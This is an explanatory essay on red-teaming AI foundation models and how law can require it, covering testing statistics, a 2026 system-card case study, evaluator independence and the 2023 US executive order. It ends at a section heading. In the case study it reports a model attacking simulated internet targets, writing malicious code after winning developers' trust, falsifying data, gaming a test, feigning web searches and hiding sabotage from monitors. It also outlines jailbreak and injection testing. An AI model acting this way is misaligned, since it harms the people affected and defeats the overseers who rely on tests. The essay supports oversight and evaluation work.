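# Red-teaming of foundation models as a regulated practice: expertise, independence, public trust and the risk of rigid rules

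## What red-teaming is and how a law can require it

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. In AI it means attacking a model, usually before release, to learn what a criminal or a careless user could get out of it. AI companies took up the practice voluntarily. Since 2023, governments in the United States, Europe and China have written red-teaming, or tests close to it, into orders, laws and technical standards, and some have also begun to regulate the testers.

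The AI models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that the word "foundation" reflects how such a model is unfinished until other developers adapt it into products. One model may end up behind a homework helper, a shop's complaints desk and a programmer's assistant. The definition's boundaries are unclear, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) doubted that "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks were precise enough for a statute.

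That range of uses makes it impossible to test everything. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) treats this as a core problem for regulators, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the same pair, makes a comparison with car brakes. A regulator can put an AI-assisted brake through the standard brake test because a brake has one job, but nobody can write an equivalent test for a model whose uses depend on what people think to type. Even the possible inputs are too many to test, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different ten-word prompts. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but real conversations run much longer than ten words, and a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Testers therefore have to sample, and according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), their test sets are many orders of magnitude smaller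 than the use a model gets after release.

### From war games to chatbots

Accounts differ on where the "red" in red-teaming comes from. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace it to the US military during the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. In both accounts, officers played the enemy to find the weak points in their own side's plan and the assumptions behind it.

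In computer security, red teams began to attack working systems. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. A successful break-in usually revealed one mistake, such as a badly set permission, that an engineer could fix with a small change. By convention, testers and owners agree on rules of engagement before the attack starts. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw gives the people responsible time to act before making it public.

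*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI. Five years later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make the largest chatbots produce harmful content. In this kind of attack, the tester talks to the model and tries to provoke an answer that its developer does not want it to give. The tester need not break into any system.

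*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes other differences between security testing and red-teaming a model. Security testers worried mainly about losses to the organisation that owned the system, while a model can also harm its users and people who have never used it. A model's failures are hard to predict and to explain afterwards, and many have no patch. Researchers have known for over a decade how to fool image classifiers with doctored pictures, but have made little progress on preventing it. Similarly, a developer who learns of a phrasing that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can block it and add a filter, but can expect somebody to find another phrasing that works.

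Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming began as a critical exercise about a whole undertaking, including whether to undertake it, and has shrunk in AI to hunting for bad outputs from a finished model. There is little agreement even on this narrower version. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises and found different goals, testers and methods, and no common standard for reporting. They found the definition in the 2023 US executive order too vague to settle any of these matters.

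### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

People often use "red-teaming" for related activities that find different things. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and wants to know whether it would help someone commit fraud.

The cheapest check is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. Staff send the chatbot 500 requests, such as "write an email that gets a pensioner to reveal her bank password", and it refuses 497. They can use the score to compare this version with the last one, and it would expose a model that helps anyone who asks. But every model gets the same questions, and none of them resembles the way a patient criminal works.

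So the company hires a red team, which includes a former fraud investigator. She says she is writing a novel and has the chatbot play a lonely engineer on an oil rig. After thirty messages, without ever asking for a scam, she has a complete set of love letters that end in a request for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this freedom to adapt to the system being tested as a key advantage over benchmarks. But the result depends on her, and she misses whatever she does not think of and whatever her instructions leave out. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, point out that a system can look free of discrimination merely because nobody put discrimination on the red team's agenda. They add that an agenda that is too detailed keeps the team from looking anywhere unexpected.

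An audit checks a developer's claims, controls or compliance, and may or may not include testing the model. The auditor in this story reads the company's files. Company policy is to fix every known failure before release. She compares the list of failures with the list of changes and finds that someone marked the love-letter problem as solved without changing anything. The red team would have had no reason to check those records. But an auditor who only reads files will pass a company that has perfect records and a chatbot full of undiscovered flaws. Confusing the two roles also does harm. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about their weak points.

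After launch, the company opens a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws. A student in Porto finds that the chatbot will write fake tax notices in Portuguese, which nobody on the red team speaks. A bounty brings in many people with unusual ideas and a wider range of languages. But they choose where to look, and a good trick may be worth more to a fraudster than the reward. If no reports arrive, the company cannot tell whether the chatbot is sound or nobody tried.

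### What a finding proves, and what a clean result proves

The love letters show that this chatbot can write them, and anyone can check this by repeating the conversation. How often it would happen and how much harm would follow remain unknown, and a swindler could also copy love letters from many other places. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, and for rarely checking what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

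A clean result is a different kind of evidence, and its strength depends on how rare the harm is. If a chatbot gives harmful help in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all come up clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for several test sizes, among them the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

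| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A chatbot that helps with fraud once in a thousand attempts will, more often than not, pass a test of 520 prompts without a failure. A clean run therefore only lets the tester put an upper limit on the failure rate. By the "rule of three" from medical statistics, *n* clean trials show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 520 prompts the limit is about one in 174, so a million attempts at fraud could still succeed more than 5,000 times.

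Clean results do have some value, as Kaur argues. Suppose we are comparing two possible harm rates, *p* and half of *p*. When *p* is one in a hundred, clean results from 520 prompts shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. At one in a thousand the factor is 1.3, and at one in ten thousand it is barely above 1. Finding nothing therefore proves little about rare harms, though it is useful evidence about common ones. This is a problem for lawmakers because the harms they fear most, such as help with a biological weapon, may well be rare, and nobody has good figures for how rare they are.

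A skilled red team can produce more evidence with fewer attempts than a list of prompts can. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides about as much evidence that the model is acceptable as 4,400 benchmark prompts that elicit no harmful response, when the harm being tested for has a rate of one in a thousand. But the tester has to know those two percentages, which means trying the campaign on a model known to have the flaw, and laboratories almost never report the results of such trials. The investigator's thirty messages also build on one another, so they make up a single trial, and a law that counts prompts would credit her with far too much evidence.

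The arithmetic also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, and neither assumption is safe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of the real ones. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than in real use. Some failures are also missing from every list of what to test for. OpenAI had not been tracking one behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

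The OpenAI team proposes replaying past conversations with the new model before release, and says this would have caught the calculator habit. This method can also miss rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Other researchers extrapolate from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating rare failures. A forecast within a factor of ten can help a developer decide where to look next, but that is a wide margin for a legal limit.

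### Three ways to write the duty

A law requiring developers to test for fraud can take several forms, and the form determines the legal effect of a clean result. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes the main forms.

A prescriptive rule states the method to use. For the chatbot, it might read: "Before release, the developer shall put the 2,000 fraud questions in the annex to the model and file every reply with the regulator." A developer who does this has complied, whether or not the replies show how the chatbot handles fraud questions outside the annex.

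A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method open: "No developer shall release a model that gives usable help with fraud in more than one of every 10,000 attempts." By Kaur's figures, a developer relying on a benchmark run with no failures would need about 30,000 independent prompts to keep the chance of passing a model at that limit below 5%. Someone would also have to define "usable" and decide whose attempts count.

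A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, carry out and document its own risk management. For fraud, such a rule could read: "The developer shall identify how criminals could use the model for fraud, have competent people attack it on that basis, record what they find and what the developer changes, and repeat the exercise for each major version." Coglianese and Crum name red-teaming as one practice that a management-based rule could require, and suggest outside audits of the firm's plan. Finding no problems would not by itself show that the developer had met this duty, since a regulator could still ask whether the search was any good.

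Real laws mix the forms. Coglianese and Crum would allow a narrow prescriptive rule inside a management-based one, such as requiring a chatbot to answer requests for self-harm instructions with crisis line details. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat specificity as a scale, with "AI systems should be safe and secure" near the general end and a named test protocol near the specific end. They would start with fairly general rules and make them more specific as regulators learn. Participants in a 2023 workshop, which Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) summarised in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, preferred that no mandate centre on red-teaming, because it is one of several tools for managing risk.

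Whatever form the law takes, much depends on details that the basic duty to red-team leaves open. Feffer and colleagues compiled a long list of questions for anyone organising a red team, and several apply directly to legislation. Are the testers the developer's own staff, a firm that the developer pays, or a public body? What skill must they have, and can they report bad news without losing the next contract? What method do they use, and how much time and access to the model do they get? Do the results go to the developer alone, to the regulator, or also to the people whom the chatbot might help to defraud? Who may change the rule, and how quickly, once the fraudsters have switched from email to cloned voices?

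## How a new model is tested before release

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model for general use at the time. It also published a system card, the safety report that a developer releases alongside a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers nearly every step of the testing, from the choice of risks to the decision to release, and summarises what several outside evaluators found. The card is OpenAI's account of its own product, so its most useful parts are the unfavourable findings and the places where an outside evaluator's result differs from OpenAI's.

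### Choosing the risks

OpenAI tests new models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). The most serious levels are High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help creating a known threat, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat. The level determines which safeguards OpenAI must have ready, so much of the testing aims to establish whether a model has reached a given level.

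The testers then decide who might attack and how. For biology, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and divided the path to a weapon into stages where AI might help. It is preparing four more scenarios for the Critical level, and held a two-day workshop on them with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists. For cybersecurity, it chose three disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It also planned for harm the model causes without anyone asking for it.

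These choices determine what later counts as a failure. OpenAI assumes that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. By that standard, a red-teamer who obtains one such answer has found something minor. If the assumption is wrong, and some attackers lack only one answer, much of the later testing measured the wrong thing. OpenAI showed the three scenarios only to selected outsiders because they could help an attacker. That is a sensible precaution, but it means very few people can check the assumption.

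### Measuring what the model can do

Before testers attack a model's safeguards, they want to know what the model could do without them. This requires elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Refusals make elicitation harder, because a model that refuses to answer a virology question may still be able to answer it.

OpenAI accounted for refusals in two ways. In the biology tests for the Critical level, it also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse (some evaluators call this "railfree"). In the tests for the High level, it used the ordinary model and counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's score.

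| Test | Threshold from human experts | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the know-how test, Astra scores well below the experts if refusals count as wrong and well above them if refusals count as correct. OpenAI took the cautious approach and counted them as correct, found Astra over the threshold on three of four tests, and treated it as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and supplied the virology questions, instead excludes refused questions, and reported a score of 57.8% for Astra on its virology test. Astra therefore has at least three defensible virology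 scores. All of them clear the threshold here, but a law with a pass mark of 60% would have to specify how to correct for refusals.

The thresholds are imprecise. Except for the 80%, which comes from the experts' most common answers, each is roughly the score that one expert in five would beat, and the groups of experts were small. The threshold for the unpublished protocols is based on the scores of twelve people with doctorates, so it is close to the third-highest.

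Some scores also measured the wrong thing. Astra got 100% on a public benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. But in one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. In a protein test, OpenAI found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. OpenAI has retired that test.

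Benchmarks could not show whether Astra could break into well-protected real systems by itself, which was the main question in cybersecurity. OpenAI's security experts therefore tested it in a laboratory on a widely used browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code and some common tools, and could run up to 64 subagents at once. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from contributing ideas.

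After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one find, a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database, but leaves out the technical details because some systems may still have the flaw. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts had seen two attacks on hardened software.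 The set-ups differed, so both results can be right. A regulator with only Irregular's result would have had a weaker case for calling the model Critical.

All of these scores are lower bounds, as OpenAI acknowledges, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could raise them. They also go out of date. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* described AI agents as able to use protein-design tools, but not consistently. In 2026, the two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were the first models to produce workable protein designs within the test's limits on time and computing power.

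### Attacking the safeguards

Astra has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, added classifiers (smaller models that scan conversations for forbidden content), and can restrict or ban accounts. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past such safeguards. OpenAI looks especially hard for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned.

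Other models did a large share of the attacking. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new ones. Much of this work used information that no customer has, including Astra's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it answers) and the safeguards' internal policies. One measured part took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single chip, excluding the computing power used by the attacking models. The old jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, but the searches found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

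On one fixed set of attacks, Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biological requests, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written those prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly, and the gap between the scores needs careful reading. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training.

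A test reveals more when the attacker gets several tries and a single success counts as a failure of the defence. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, ran such a test with malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is an improvement, but an attacker who kept trying would still succeed against it in about one scenario in twelve.

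Four private red-teaming firms combined human attackers with automated methods. They had more than black-box access, since the testing interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI rated jailbreaks by how much forbidden behaviour they unlocked, and then by how much of the model's skill remained, because some jailbreaks make a model comply but leave it unable to do the task well. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

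This is a little surprising, because OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks. The firms may have attacked after the repairs, needed the chain of thought, or found things that fell below the threshold. All four had tested OpenAI's models before, which makes them better attackers but also gives them a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

A model can pass any test of safeguards by refusing everything, so testers must also measure whether it still answers legitimate requests. SecureBio sorted a set of biological requests into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of those it should answer, down from 99%.

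### Testing what the model does unasked

Besides testing for misuse by people with bad intentions, OpenAI tested whether Astra would break rules by itself. It planted a forbidden shortcut in the test system surrounding very hard hacking exercises, so that a model could get the answer by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at this attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

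The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, simulated a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, in some cases after inventing identities and making honest contributions to win the developers' trust. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

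OpenAI's count of zero and the institute's 12% are both accurate, and the difference between them is the card's best argument for bringing in outsiders. The institute had a different idea of what might go wrong, and it found a failure that the developer's test could not show. It also reports that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted the flaws in it. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has recognized that the environment is simulated.

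Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it reason, Astra wrote in its notes that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, given the short testing time and how often Astra mentioned being evaluated.

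### Repair, retest and release

The clearest record of a repair comes from the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and concerns companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. A model that helped customers evade the screening would remove an important barrier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had already described a railfree model finding a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

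According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to evade screening, although earlier models had refused in the same conditions. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, and the repaired model refused every request in the test. The evaluators delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began.

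Customers would probably never have noticed the fault, because every version with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio found it only because it could switch off one layer and test the one beneath. A tester with ordinary access would have found no problem, and anyone who later jailbroke the classifiers would have reached a model with almost no resistance of its own. The retest used the same tasks that had exposed the fault, which raises the suspicion that a developer might train a model to pass only those tasks. SecureBio tries to prevent this by forbidding developers to train on its tests and by keeping some tasks secret.

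Findings do not always lead to repairs. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study based on 17 semi-structured interviews, red-teamers from various organisations described internal resistance and inertia, and colleagues who sidelined them. They also described risks to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release, partly because the testing had not started from how such people use a product. The study recommends red-teaming throughout development instead of at the end. Seventeen interviews can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. System cards do not show this either, because they list faults and fixes but omit the arguments in between.

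OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, with details that the public card omits. Based on this report, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections, and then judged that these protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

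No test produces that judgement, and some of the evidence counted against it. Astra's chain of thought had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. In chains of thought of similar length, Astra could shape its writing as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because it judged Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. That may well be right, but the people who weighed the evidence worked for the company that stood to gain from the release.

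OpenAI kept changing the card after the launch. On 9 September it rewrote parts of the alignment section and said more about the limits of its tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Astra fell short of the High level for self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached it eleven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A rule that required one test a year could have missed that change.

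### Standards for the outside evaluator

The outside evaluators depended on OpenAI for access in nearly all of this work, and evaluators sometimes depend on a developer for money too. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, to protect their independence. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it complies.

On access and resources, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and must state in its public report if they were not enough for a proper assessment. For GPT-5.5, for example, SecureBio reported that it had two versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filter off. An evaluator can cite the standard when it asks for access, but the standard gives it no power to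 obtain that access, so its only remedy is to complain in public.

The clause on conflicts of interest allows some payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which were paid for. It accepts no funding that depends on the results and lets no developer control its work. These rules prevent the most blatant pressure, but an evaluator that wants early access to the next model still has a reason to be tactful about the current one, and disclosure does little to remove that incentive.

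Analytic autonomy means that SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove unfavourable findings.

The duty of transparency covers the tests, tools and settings, the results, the versions of the model and the length of access. Developers' own reports have often omitted such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

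The last heading, on sensitive information, is in tension with the duty of transparency. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help cause harm. It states whether these omissions materially affect its conclusions, but readers have to take that statement on trust.

Under its own rules, SecureBio also withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and reports only overall scores, so that nobody can train a model on the particular tasks it failed. When the results are suitable for the public, it publishes its own report beside the developer's, so that the company cannot quote its findings out of context. This account comes from SecureBio itself, and readers can check only some of it. They can check details such as the dates and versions in each report, but they cannot see the negotiations over access or the passages removed before publication.

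Other arrangements leave the developer with more control. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence, disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR deserves credit for telling its readers. But a right of approval is much broader than a right to point out trade secrets, and readers cannot know whether OpenAI's review changed the report.

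The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, describes a two-stage process in which a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work. Outside assessors can support either stage "where appropriate" by confirming the company's claims, bringing independent methods or supplying missing expertise. In this account, they complement the developer's own assessment. AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, instead requires evaluators to reach an independent judgement, even when the developer dislikes it.

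OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is about whether a test measures what it should. Many earlier evaluations prompted a model as if it were a chatbot answering a user's question. That is a poor way to test a model that works for hours with tools, as Astra did on the browser. The result then depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the developer knows its own harness best. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting one up. Outsiders may need that kind of help to avoid underestimating a model, but their method becomes less independent as they take more of it.

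Governments have also begun to write guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links public bodies from nine countries and the EU, published best practices for third-party evaluators.

### Time and access since o3

Complaints about rushed testing became public in April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3. The *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week for their safety checks, whereas GPT-4's testers had had months. OpenAI told the newspaper that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR then wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software around it, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

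Both positions have some merit. Automated attackers can now do in days what would take people years, judging by the GPU-hours spent on Astra. But automation does not help a small outside group that has to learn how a new model behaves, build a scenario nobody has tried and read the transcripts. METR worried that a hurried test makes a model look less capable than it is.

Since then, outside testers' access to models has improved more than the time they get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risks. Apollo did not get Sol's chain of thought, so when it looked for signs that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested, it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Testing time varied just as much. Apollo had three days with Astra, while SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and almost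 three weeks with Astra, which was long enough for a fix and a retest. OpenAI decided how much access and time each tester got.

Giving evaluators deeper access also carries risks. To measure a model's full hacking ability, they often need a version with its safeguards lowered. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two of its outside partners.

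## The 2023 US executive order and the voluntary tests that followed

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under its own policy. No federal law required it to red-team the model or to tell anyone what it found. The United States has come closest to such a requirement with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked less than fifteen months later.

### What the 2023 order required

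*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Under this definition, the testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation, and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. This wording made all of these features optional, so a developer's own staff could arguably have met the definition with an afternoon of hostile prompts.

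The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that was good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

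A company cannot know whether an unfinished model will meet that description, so the order also included a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A developer could calculate the number of operations before training began, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

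These companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and their red-team results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty. The red-teaming was supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days to write it, so the duty would start about six months before the guidance was due.

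In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but a company that had done none had nothing to report. While the order was in force, Andrew Eichen wrote about it for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and understood it to require developers to red-team their models to the "forthcoming" standards. That was probably the intention, but the text only required them to report results.

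### What one group asked NIST to write

NIST invited comments in December 2023. One reply, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024), came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit that studies how to manage the risks of advanced AI. IAPS wrote that outside testers need access, independence, expertise and resources, and proposed what NIST should recommend on each.

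They thought the ordinary commercial interface to a model might reveal too little. They wanted testers to have a research interface that lets them train the model further or compare it with related models, with enough security to stop the weights from leaking. They also thought testers should decide the scope and methods of their tests, so that they are independent. NIST should write standards for who selects and pays testers and who sees the results, and ideally a separate board would police testers' conflicts of interest.

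Some of the knowledge needed to test models for nuclear or biological weapons risks is classified or held by few people, so developers might have to work with government agencies or pay experts more. As a rough guide to the time needed, the group cited GPT-4's six months of evaluation before release.

The group also noticed a conflict in its own advice. If developers supply the money and computing power, the testers depend on them. The group suggested public funding or government computing power as a remedy.

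Ee and colleagues asked NIST to specify which dangerous abilities to test for, but to let testers choose how to elicit them, because rigid methods may soon become obsolete. But they also wanted NIST to define the different kinds of red-teaming, explain how to model threats, and describe how to simulate a persistent and well-funded attacker. These requests were sensible, but they were a lot for NIST to settle in 270 days.

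### From deadline to revocation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 21 December 2023 | NIST's request for comments appears |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for Commerce to impose the reporting duty |
| 26 July 2024 | Deadline for NIST's guidelines; NIST publishes a first draft on the misuse of dual-use models |
| September 2024 | Commerce proposes a rule for regular reporting |
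| January 2025 | NIST publishes a second draft; Trump revokes the order on the 20th |

The interim duty took effect, at least formally. In late January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel reports. But when Trump revoked the order, NIST's misuse guidance was still a draft and Commerce's rule still a proposal. The full duty, which would have required companies to test by a common federal method and report comparable results, never took effect.

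A mandate that depends on a method nobody has written yet can lapse before anyone has to follow it. Writing a method into the order in October 2023 would have avoided the delay, but that method would have suited the chatbots of the time and might have been of little use for testing a model that works on a browser exploit for 29 hours.

Another possible explanation is that politics ended the order and the state of red-teaming methods hardly mattered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump revoked it on the day he took office, through another order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Finished guidelines would not have protected it, since a president can withdraw a predecessor's order at will. Methods were still unsettled in June 2026, when Trump ordered his own tests.

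Politics is a better explanation than the lack of a testing method for why the order ended. The lack of a method probably explains why so little remained afterwards, because no company had yet built its testing around a federal standard. A statute would have been harder to undo, but if it had depended on guidelines that were not yet written, it could have had no effect for just as long.

Voluntary testing continued after the executive order ended. Under Biden, NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements rested on the companies' consent, not on the order's reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that they left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST's testing unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looks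 at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

In May 2026 the government signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

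### The secret framework of August 2026

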